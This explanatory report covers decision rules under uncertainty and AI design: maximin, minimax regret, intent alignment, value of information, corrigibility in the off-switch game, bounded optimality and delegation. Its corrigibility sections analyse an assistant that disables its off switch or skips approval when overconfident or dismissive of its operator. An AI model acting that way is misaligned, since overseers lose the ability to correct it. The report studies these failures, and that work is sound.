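Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows this rule for some set of priors if and only if its preferences meet a short list of conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, but one is a weaker version of a condition called independence. Independence usually requires that an agent who prefers one act to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third act. The weaker version requires this only when the third act has the same value in every state.

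They reason that mixing can provide a hedge. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on in urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so mixing removes an uncertainty that each bet has on its own. The theorem shows that cautious preferences can follow a definite logic, though it doesn't show that anyone ought to have them.

This rule is often less cautious than maximin over the states themselves. With a range of 30% to 70%, the sailor's lowest expected utility aboard is 74, so she stays at home. If a survey narrowed the range to between 50% and 70%, her lowest expected utility aboard would be 110 and she would go. Maximin over the two states would keep her at home if there were any chance that the boat was unseaworthy.

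*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses one set of priors to define two standards. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Going to sea after the survey meets both standards. Staying at home before the survey is only subjectively rational, so someone with the same evidence could reasonably object to that choice.

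### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a different cautious rule in 1951. For each act and state, the agent calculates the regret, which is the gap between that act's result and the best result available in that state. The agent then picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. In the example below, the two rules lead to different choices.

| | Good state | Bad state | Worst result | Largest regret |
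|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Risky act | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Maximin picks the safe act, because its worst outcome is 5 and the risky act's is 0. Minimax regret picks the risky act, because choosing it forgoes at most 5, in the bad state, while choosing the safe act can forgo 7, in the good state. An expected utility maximizer takes the risky act if the probability p of the good state is above 5/12, since the act's expected utility, 12p, is then more than 5. With two acts and two states, minimax regret always agrees with expected utility at even odds, so using it implicitly treats the states as equally likely.

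Minimax regret can also recommend dividing a population between two options. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for a planner who can split people between two treatments. If the two acts were treatments, the planner would give the risky one to 7/12 of the patients. The average regret would then be about 2.9 in either state, whereas it could be as high as 5 if everyone got the risky treatment. Maximin would still give everyone the safe treatment.

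An act with low maximum regret does nearly as well as the best available act in every state. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) favors regret for judging treatment rules and calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative". But regret only compares an act with the alternatives, so an act with low maximum regret still has a terrible outcome in any state where even the best act does.

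An act's regret also depends on the other available options. Suppose the agent can also take a bet that pays 11 in the bad state and nothing in the good one. The largest regrets are now 7 for the safe act, 11 for the risky act and 12 for the bet. The agent therefore switches from the risky act to the safe one because of an option it doesn't take. An agent who followed maximin or maximized expected utility would never switch for this reason.

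*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) objects to this dependence and chooses maximin for planning a patient's treatment over several stages. Under its assumptions, a planner can find the maximin plan by working backwards one stage at a time, which would not be possible with minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses data from a study of social norms to show another problem with minimax regret. A plan with the smallest maximum regret before the data arrive can recommend irrational acts afterwards. The paper proposes a version of minimax regret that avoids this.

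### Ignoring how likely the worst case is

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd. He was criticizing John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, in which people use the rule to choose their society's institutions without knowing what place they will have in it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the other job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

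It would also have Jill, the doctor with three drugs, prescribe the safe drug A even when she is 99.9% sure that B is the cure.

Under maximin, sometimes no amount of evidence can change the decision. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many of them would vote for a new policy, but not how much anyone would gain or lose from it. A planner using maximin keeps the status quo whatever the vote, because the policy's opponents might all fall to 0 while its supporters gain almost nothing. A planner using minimax regret adopts the policy if the share of people who prefer it is greater than the population's current average welfare. If that average is 0.6, the policy needs more than 60% of the vote.

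Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, her choice implies that she thinks the result she bets on is at least as likely as the other. In his view, someone who follows maximin in effect gives the worst case a probability of one, or nearly one.

That goes too far, because Jill's choice of A fits any probability between 5% and 95% that B is the cure. And in Ellsberg's example, several choices together may fit no probability. Harsanyi found the postulates behind expected utility compelling, so he would presumably have called those choices irrational. The dispute is then about whether rationality requires independence, and the hedging argument is a good reason to doubt that it does.

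His point about airplanes and streets still seems right. Defenders of robust decision making, which looks for acts that do acceptably well across a range of plausible models, can accept it and let evidence determine the range. Simeone gives a formula for doing this. Suppose 55 of 100 similar boats were seaworthy, and the sailor's boat comes from the same source. With 95% confidence, the true rate is within 15 percentage points of 55%, so it could be as low as 40%. Her lowest expected utility aboard is then about 92, so she should stay at home. If 550 of 1,000 boats were seaworthy, the margin would shrink to 5 points and her lowest expected utility would rise to about 111, so she should go.

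Simeone shows that estimates of expected utility that treat a figure like her 55% as exact are too optimistic about half the time in large samples. The robust figure is too optimistic at most 5% of the time. If she wants more confidence than that, she has to consider a wider range, which lowers the robust figure.

The caution can also disappear when the evidence is good enough. In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, if the data show exactly how patients respond to each treatment, only one case remains to consider, so maximin gives the same plan as maximizing the expected result.

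The traveler could ignore the least likely states, up to a total probability of 5%, and apply maximin to the rest. She would then fly, but only because the crash no longer counts. A better compromise is to judge each act by its average result in the worst 5% of cases, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 50 and death −1,000,000. She should then fly if the chance of a crash is below about one in 400,000. If she maximized expected utility, as Harsanyi advises, she would accept a chance of up to about one in 20,000. Conditional value-at-risk is therefore the more cautious measure, but it still takes likelihood into account.

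### Which states to include

A worst-case rule's advice can depend on a single column. Suppose the sailor adds a column for a flood that destroys her home town. Staying there would then be worth 10, while life aboard would still be worth at least 20. Under maximin, she should now go to sea, however unlikely the flood is.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, note that decision theory has no method for drawing up the list of states. An agent may wrongly reject an act as dominated if the list is too short, or keep considering acts that it should reject if the list is too long. Dominitz and Manski earlier advised decision makers to use a "realistic" list, but now consider that advice too vague.

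They propose giving each state a weight between 0 and 1, called its degree of membership. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1, so an agent can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously. Multiplying each regret by its state's weight works well. In the example with the safe and risky acts, if the bad state has a weight of 1, the agent takes the risky act only when the good state's weight is above 5/7.

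Multiplying the utilities in the same way and then applying maximin can go badly wrong. If every utility is positive and the agent rules out a state by giving it a weight of zero, every act's worst weighted result is the zero in that state, so maximin ranks all the acts equally.

Dominitz and Manski also allow for an unlisted state, about which the agent knows only roughly how much better or worse one act could be than another. Suppose releasing the conservationist's moth is better than keeping it by 10 if it eats the cactus and worse by 1 if it doesn't, and both states have a weight of 1. In a state that she hasn't thought of, releasing it might be worse by as much as 50 but would never be better. Under minimax regret, she should release the moth if that state's weight is below 0.2 and keep it if the weight is higher. This makes the precautionary principle, which favors options with fewer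 bad surprises, precise.

The weights may be as hard to justify as probabilities. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to give a weight to an unlisted state, and they plan to study whether real decision makers find the idea useful. But it is also hard to give an unlisted state a probability. Dominitz and Manski cite a study by the economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent that represents the US central bank as averaging over three models of the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists hadn't developed two of the models by 1960, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of those a starting probability of 1%.

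Sargent and Lars Peter Hansen had taken a more cautious approach to monetary policy. Their central bank starts with one approximate model and prepares for the worst among all the models within a set statistical distance of it. The bank doesn't have to assign a probability to each model, but somebody still has to choose the distance. The guaranteed minimum covers only the models within that distance, and proofs about AI systems have the same limit.

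### When every act could end in disaster

Harsanyi's example assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying if she stays at home. In reality she might die in either city, so both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them.

The same thing happens if Jill runs out of drug A. Drugs B and C both have a worst result of −100, so they tie under maximin even if she is 99% sure that B is the cure. They also tie under minimax regret, because each has a largest regret of 200. Tossing a coin would raise her worst-case expected utility to 0, since that is its value whichever drug is the cure, but she would be ignoring excellent evidence and would kill half of such patients.

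A set of probabilities does help. If Jill puts the chance that B is the cure between 80% and 99%, the lowest expected utility is 60 for B and −98 for C, so she should prescribe B. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) describes such rules as hybrids, because they average over states where the decision maker has probabilities and guard against the worst where she doesn't. The patient might still die, whatever rule Jill uses to choose between B and C.

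Drug A made the original choice much easier, and a designer can try to give an agent a similar option. Simeone notes that an agent may be able to abstain, perhaps by passing the decision to a human, or choose a "safe" act that guarantees a certain level of utility in every state consistent with its observations.

Suppose the prize behind one of the two doors is worth 100, the disaster behind the other is worth −100, and walking away is worth 0. Under maximin, the agent should walk away unless it is certain where the prize is. An agent with a set of probabilities can instead choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility. If its signal is right between 60% and 90% of the time, following it has a minimum expected utility of 20, so the agent should open a door. If the signal might be right only 40% of the time, the minimum is −20, and the agent should walk away.

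A designer also has to decide how to score abstention. Simeone mentions giving the agent a fixed penalty or counting the utility of whatever decision follows. The penalty is simpler, but counting the utility shows whether handing over the decision helps. Handing it over doesn't improve the odds if the human knows no more about the doors than the agent does.

Safe defaults aren't always available. A pilot can decline to take off in bad weather but has no such option in mid-flight, and Harry's patient might lose a foot if Harry does nothing. Even a good default can lead to poor results if an agent uses it too often. Pessimistic learning agents are especially at risk of this, because they can miss rewards by never trying the actions that lead to them.

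## The view that the design goal is an agent that tries to do the right thing

Designers can't guarantee that an agent will produce good outcomes, but they need a goal they can achieve. Some AI safety researchers therefore think designers should first get an agent's aims and decision procedure right, and treat its success as a separate question that depends on its knowledge and skill.

### An assistant who may err

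*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realizing that H would mind. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because he uses the word only for motives, so knowing more would make the assistant better but not more aligned. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

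Suppose the assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this aligned behavior because the assistant is trying to do whatever H wants (philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading), even though it is mistaken about what that is. If H mentions the oranges, this assistant will buy them instead, while an assistant that simply aims to buy apples has no reason to change its plan.

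This standard is less demanding than Howard's or Russell and Norvig's, since a well-meaning assistant can meet it while reasoning badly from good evidence. It is closer to Ross's later view of duty. Christiano is trying to separate one problem from several others, and he accepts that a broader definition would also be defensible. Zimmerman's complaint that such a standard is too permissive would be fair if Christiano were defining a good decision.

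Christiano also calls his definition "extremely imprecise." It isn't clear what "trying" means for an AI system. A system may not be trying to achieve what its training rewarded, just as humans aren't motivated by reproductive fitness merely because evolution selected them for it. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying." And if a system is too limited to recognize H or communicate with H, it may not make sense to ask whether it is aligned.

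### Motivation and competence

In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared two ways of dividing up the work of building AI systems that do what people want. Designers can first define the behavior they want, perhaps as a utility function, and then find a way to obtain it. Shah called this the split into definition and optimization. Alternatively, they can first build a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred this split into motivation and competence, for several reasons:

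- It puts the most urgent difficulty in one place. A well-motivated system would make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause human extinction.
- People already seem able to solve the motivation problem. It is easy to imagine one person sincerely trying to help another, but nobody knows how to derive the best possible behavior for someone's goals, or could carry it out.
- Small errors may do less damage. If a definition is slightly wrong, a powerful optimizer may exploit the difference and produce terrible results, whereas a slightly less competent helper probably causes slightly bigger problems.
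- The operator and the system can keep talking. This fits awkwardly with a definition that designers have to finish in advance.
- Years of modeling AI systems as expected utility maximizers had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah also listed drawbacks: the split is informal, few people had worked on it, and many researchers would say that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like an expected utility maximizer anyway, which would bring back the old problems.

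The comparison with people shows that a helper with good motives is possible, but people who help each other share a biology and usually much of an upbringing, and software shares neither with them. Nor does it show how to train software to have such motives. Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy have also criticized the split between motive and competence, partly over how serious the problems left to competence are.

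"Competence" includes both how much an agent knows, which designers often can't control, and how well it uses what it knows, which they can at least try to control. A designer who wants the sound chooser described at the start of this report therefore has to ask for more than good motives.

### Aim and calibration

Suppose an assistant is shopping for H, who likes either apples or oranges. The right fruit is worth 10 to H and the wrong fruit is worth nothing.

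The designer should make the assistant aim to buy whatever fruit H wants, rather than a particular kind of fruit. Then anything the assistant learns about H's tastes can change what it buys. It still takes some luck for its current beliefs about those tastes to be true.

Those beliefs should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims the assistant considers 70% likely are true. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that H likes apples. If the assistant buys apples, H gets 7 on average. If it asks H first, H gets 10, so asking is worth up to 3. An overconfident assistant that is 99% sure H likes apples thinks asking is worth only 0.1, so it won't ask if the interruption would reduce H's payoff by even 0.2. A calibrated assistant with the same motive would also buy apples if it couldn't ask, but it would accept that interruption because it expects H to gain more from being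 asked.

A calibrated agent can still be poorly informed. An assistant that knows only that 70% of its customers like apples can assign each customer a 70% chance of liking them and be perfectly calibrated. If it then brings everyone an apple, three in ten customers will get a fruit they don't like.

### When information is worth its cost

Christiano says that an aligned assistant would decide whether to ask H a question by considering how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Decision theorists have a related theorem about the value of evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains the version that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. Frank Ramsey had proved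 a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931.

According to Good's theorem, an expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. It expects to do better unless the same act would be best whatever the evidence turned out to be.

The proof compares two sums. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility of act j given evidence k, multiplied by the probability of k.

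- An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).
- An agent that chooses at once has to use one act for every result, so it expects maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The upper sum can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still choose the same act whatever it sees.

Now suppose the assistant can't reach H but could look for an old shopping receipt. The receipt shows H's favorite fruit 80% of the time and the other fruit 20% of the time.

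| | H likes apples | H likes oranges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt shows apples | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Receipt shows oranges | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.38 |

If the receipt shows apples, the assistant should buy apples. If it shows oranges, the chance that H likes oranges rises to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so the assistant should buy oranges. It then gets the right fruit with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.8, which raises the expected value from 7 to 8. The assistant should look for the receipt only if searching lowers the expected value by less than 1.

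If the assistant had started out 90% sure of apples, the receipt would not help it decide. Even after seeing a receipt that showed oranges, it would be about 69% sure of apples and would still buy them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that looking at the receipt will help this time. At the original 70%, there is a 14% chance that the receipt will lead the assistant to reject the right fruit, and a 24% chance that it will prevent a mistake.

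Skyrms spells out other assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change what the agent wants to know about. In an Abbott and Costello movie, for example, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to learn from the evidence in the standard way and then to choose well. If it expected to misread everything it saw, it might do better not to look.

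The theorem fails for evidential decision theorists. Skyrms imagines offering one of them a free look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The theorist would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she refuses to look. The agent in Wells's game who paid $2,000 not to see a light had a similar reason. A designer who wants an agent to seek information therefore has some reason not to make it an evidential decision theorist.

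### Options, correction and reasons

The assistant can sometimes postpone a choice instead of asking about it. Suppose H has to fly on either Monday or Tuesday and will say which tomorrow, but fares go up tonight. The assistant thinks Monday is 60% likely. A fixed ticket is worth 100 to H on the right day and 0 on the wrong one, so a Monday ticket has an expected value of 60. A flexible ticket works on either day but costs 10 more, so it is worth 90 after the extra cost. The assistant should buy the flexible ticket unless it is more than 90% sure of the day.

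A calibrated agent that expects to learn something will already give up some immediate benefit to keep its options open. A designer who doubts the agent's calibration may want it to give up more than its own probabilities justify. This lets the agent use information it gets later, but that information may never arrive, and sometimes no available option is flexible.

Accepting correction is harder to derive from expected utility alone. Suppose the assistant has a plan with an 80% chance of being worth 10 to H and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If H can tell whether the plan is good, and would stop a bad one without any loss, waiting for approval has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The assistant should wait, because H's answer is valuable evidence about the plan.

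But suppose the assistant believes that H approves or rejects plans at random. Waiting is then worth only 1, so by its own estimate the assistant should go ahead without approval. An assistant that is certain its plan is good also expects to gain nothing by waiting. An agent that accepts correction only when it expects this to help may therefore stop accepting it just when the agent is wrongly confident in itself or wrongly dismissive of its operator. A designer who wants it to accept correction in those cases has to build this in separately, and even then the operator can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices.

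This is also a reason to have the agent leave a record of its reasoning. As in poker, it may take a very long time to tell a good choice from a slightly worse one by results alone. If the agent records what it believed, which options it considered and how it compared them, H may find a mistake after a single decision. The record is useful only if it describes the reasoning that produced the choice, and it can't reveal a fact that neither the agent nor H knows.

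### Giving obedience priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to build acceptance of correction into an agent's goals. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues (2015) gave five criteria for such an agent: it shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from asking, doesn't bring about its own shutdown, creates only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

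Nayebi's basic model is a one-round game in which neither the assistant nor the human sees the true state directly. The assistant can wait for approval of an act, disable the off switch and act, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the act or shuts the assistant down. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, each with a different weight.

| Utility | What the assistant has to do for a high score |
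|---|---|
| Deference | Wait for approval |
| Switch access | Leave the off switch as likely to work as before |
| Truthfulness | Make only true statements |
| Low impact | Leave a range of other goals as achievable as before |
| Task | Do something useful |

Waiting scores 1 for deference, and the other two moves score −1. The weights make this difference count for more than anything the assistant could gain on the lower utilities by not waiting. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in this game waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and only then pursues the task.

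That result follows almost directly from rewarding the assistant for waiting. The proof is useful because it shows how large the weights have to be, but it assumes that the assistant really has these utilities. A further theorem by Nayebi allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning. The chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact in a single round is at most a constant times the total error. A designer can't make this bound very small just by raising every weight, because an error in a heavily weighted utility also counts for more.

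Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent. Suppose the assistant's plan has an even chance of being worth 10 or costing 30, and the human approves everything without reading it. The assistant waits for approval every time, but the human still loses 10 on average. To prove that the assistant's expected usefulness is at least zero, Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant, meaning that they shut the assistant down whenever the available information favors doing so. Nayebi also assumes that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

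The first version of the paper, from July 2025, extends the result to many rounds, but only if each safety margin is larger than anything at stake in later rounds. Given the required order of the weights, this is possible only if the assistant values a reward in the next round at less than about a ninth of the same reward now, and an assistant that shortsighted could hardly plan. The bound on failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round. If the assistant values the next round at a tenth of the present one, a bound of 0.1% for one round becomes 11.1% for three. For four, it exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out.

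In the abstract of the November 2025 revision, Nayebi claims a complete formal solution to corrigibility but sensibly restricts the claim to "in the off-switch game". Outside the game, people might tamper with an agent, and Nayebi proves that no program can tell, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. This is because someone could build an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computation finishes, and no general method can predict whether computations finish. Checking whether an agent breaks the rules within a limited number of steps is more manageable.

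*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a method for converting nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent those updates without penalty. Its stated aim is to do this without making the agent worse at its task.

### Agents that run out of time

The calculations in the fruit and ticket examples are quick, but most real choices are too complicated for an agent to find the option with the highest expected utility before it has to act. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that a chess program might always find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

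An agent that calculates how long to think spends time on that calculation too, and it may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian propose choosing among programs instead of acts. A program is *bounded optimal* for a given machine and set of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility there. In symbols, l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the average value of running l on M across the environments E. If the machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one is bounded optimal, though finding it may be very hard.

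Their main example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and sorts them into bins. If it hasn't sorted or rejected a letter by the time the next one arrives, it jams. They illustrate the effect of a deadline with three rules that take different amounts of time. In the table, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a rule that hasn't finished by then scores zero.

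| Rule | Value if it finishes | Seconds needed | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow rule gives the best answers, but the machine does better with the medium one. Russell and Subramanian prove that a machine with a known deadline should run the best rule that finishes in time, so the slow rule would be best if the deadline always came after exactly 8 seconds. If each second of thinking instead reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the machine should run the rule with the highest value after that reduction.

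When the deadline is uncertain, running several rules in order can be better than running just one. Suppose the quick rule took 1 second and had a value of 0.4. On its own, it would be worth 0.36. Following it with the slow rule would raise this to 0.42, because the machine would have an answer ready early and might still get a better one.

Bounded optimality gives designers a standard of skill that some real agent can meet. But the standard depends on the designer's choice of environments, and a program that is best on average can do terribly in the environment it actually encounters. The standard also doesn't require good motives. Russell and Subramanian care about what a program does, not whether it reasons or represents a goal, and the letter sorter isn't trying to do what anyone wants. In that respect, their standard is closer to judging procedures by their expected results than to Christiano's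 definition.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the cases so far, the designer has known what good reasoning would be, even if the agent couldn't carry it out, but designers don't always know this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It should obviously take the $10, but it is less clear how it should reason its way to that choice if it knows its own program and treats itself as part of the world.

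The agent tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." If it proves one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though a proof that $5 is better seems impossible.

1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
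2. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the $5.
3. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this fact about itself.
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", one can prove P.
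6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent has the right aim, knows everything relevant about its situation, and makes no logical mistake. It goes wrong because it treats a true "if" statement about an act it won't perform as a description of what that act would cause.

Ordinary probabilities don't solve the problem. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected utility of taking it requires dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant consider adding a little uncertainty, but the agent may then reach silly conclusions about the unlikely act. For example, it might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect to do badly in that case, and so avoid turning right.

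Another idea is to have the agent occasionally try each act at random, so that it learns what each one leads to. This often helps, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where it misleads the agent. An agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so the agent may conclude from its experiments that stealing is profitable. If the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the program and wouldn't hire it.

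Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has fully explained how an agent should think about acts it won't take, not because they worry that intelligent machines will actually lose $5 this way. People do this kind of thinking easily, but attempts to write down the method keep running into problems like the one in the example. So nobody can yet say exactly what "would" means in the design goal "choose whatever would have the best results", at least for agents that can predict their own choices.

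### How much to hand over

Real agents will have imperfect motives and reasoning, and people still have to decide whether to use them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that people already delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The paper analyzes delegation in terms of the agent's accuracy, its values, and its reach, meaning the choices available to it. It assumes that both parties maximize expected utility and that the person can assign probabilities to what the agent believes and wants.

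The paper uses a 2021 result by Dorst and colleagues to show that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an agent who shares her values only if she "totally trusts" the agent. For example, if she learns that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least 50, she must then expect the plan to be worth at least 50 too. The same must hold for every other plan and value.

The requirement is stricter when the person and the agent may have different values. Suppose the person learns exactly what the agent believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should hand over every decision only if the agent shares every preference she then has between acts. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough.

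A person can delegate a narrower set of decisions under much weaker conditions. In one example, someone thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks these forecasts are far too cautious, since it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. If the bet costs 90 cents and pays $1, the agent will turn it down even when rain is certain. She should still let the agent decide, because at every price it does at least as well as she would on her own.

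Greater reach can also make delegation worthwhile. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each faces a random box from the boxes they can reach. They open a box unless its average payoff is negative.

| Box | Possible payoffs, equally likely | Average payoff | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
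| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Only Bob |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Only Bob |

Alice makes 0.67 per box on average by leaving box 3 closed. Bob makes 1.90 because he can also reach boxes 4 and 5. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob even if he keeps 1 per box as a fee.

Alice might tolerate worse motives than that. If Bob opened all five boxes just because he liked opening them, he would still average a gain of 1.57 per box. But if boxes 4 and 5 lost on average what they now gain, the same habit would lose Alice an average of 1.43 per box, and she would do better to choose for herself. An agent's motives can therefore do more good or harm when more options are within its reach.

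This supports Christiano's priorities for agents that will make nearly all of a person's decisions, since no amount of skill makes up for a difference in values across every possible choice. But even an agent that wants exactly what the person wants has to meet the total trust condition, so she also needs good reason to rely on its judgment. For a single errand, she can accept an agent with a somewhat different aim if its skill makes up for the difference.

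## Whether mistakes can be undone

Most guarantees for learning agents depend on the agent being able to undo its mistakes and learn from them. For example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges can go back to the shop, and will know to buy oranges next time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Without that assumption, even an agent that learns very quickly can make a mistake it can't recover from.

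### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers. In one world, the left lever gives a reward of 1 each time the agent pulls it, while the right lever gives no reward and permanently breaks the machine. In the other world, the levers are swapped. The agent knows that it is in one of these worlds but not which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of environments like this to show that no agent can guarantee low regret.

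The proof resembles the one about the two doors. The agent has seen nothing before its first pull, so the probability p that it starts with the left lever is the same in both worlds. If the first pull is wrong, the agent gets nothing over all T rounds, while the best policy gets T. Its expected regret is therefore at least (1 − p)T if the left lever is the good one, and at least pT if the right lever is. These bounds add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one world.

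The agent's regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one world, however well it learns. Here it learns which world it is in from a single pull. If the wrong lever didn't break the machine, the agent could use that knowledge, and its regret would never exceed 1.

As with the doors, a good prior helps only on average. Kosoy describes two common ways around the problem. Some researchers assume there are no traps, often by requiring that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Under that comparison, an agent that broke the machine yesterday has no regret today, because no policy could do better with a broken machine.

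According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret in this sense across broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery, unless the simulator captures everything that matters about the real task.

### AIXI and its prior

An agent with enough prior knowledge could avoid a trap without trying it first. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known theoretical model of a Bayesian agent that can cope with any environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. In the usual version, an environment's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No computer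 can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as an ideal.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters to an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the language changes its total number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it can matter enormously to an agent that acts. Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior:

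1. Pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Imagine a world that behaves just as an ordinary AIXI would expect while the agent follows this policy, but pays zero forever once the agent departs from it.
3. Give this world ten times as much prior weight as everything an ordinary AIXI believes.
4. As long as the agent follows the policy, both sets of beliefs make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights.
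5. On a scale from 0 to 1, departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third digit correctly. The agent expects 1/3 per digit and stays with the policy, although it could average 1/2 by tossing a coin.

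The bettor who was sure that it hardly ever rained could have corrected that belief by watching the weather, but this agent could find out that its fear is mistaken only by taking the acts it fears. Because it never takes them, it may do badly forever, even though it maximizes expected reward without error.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference" prior, under which every policy looks equally good to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel" prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

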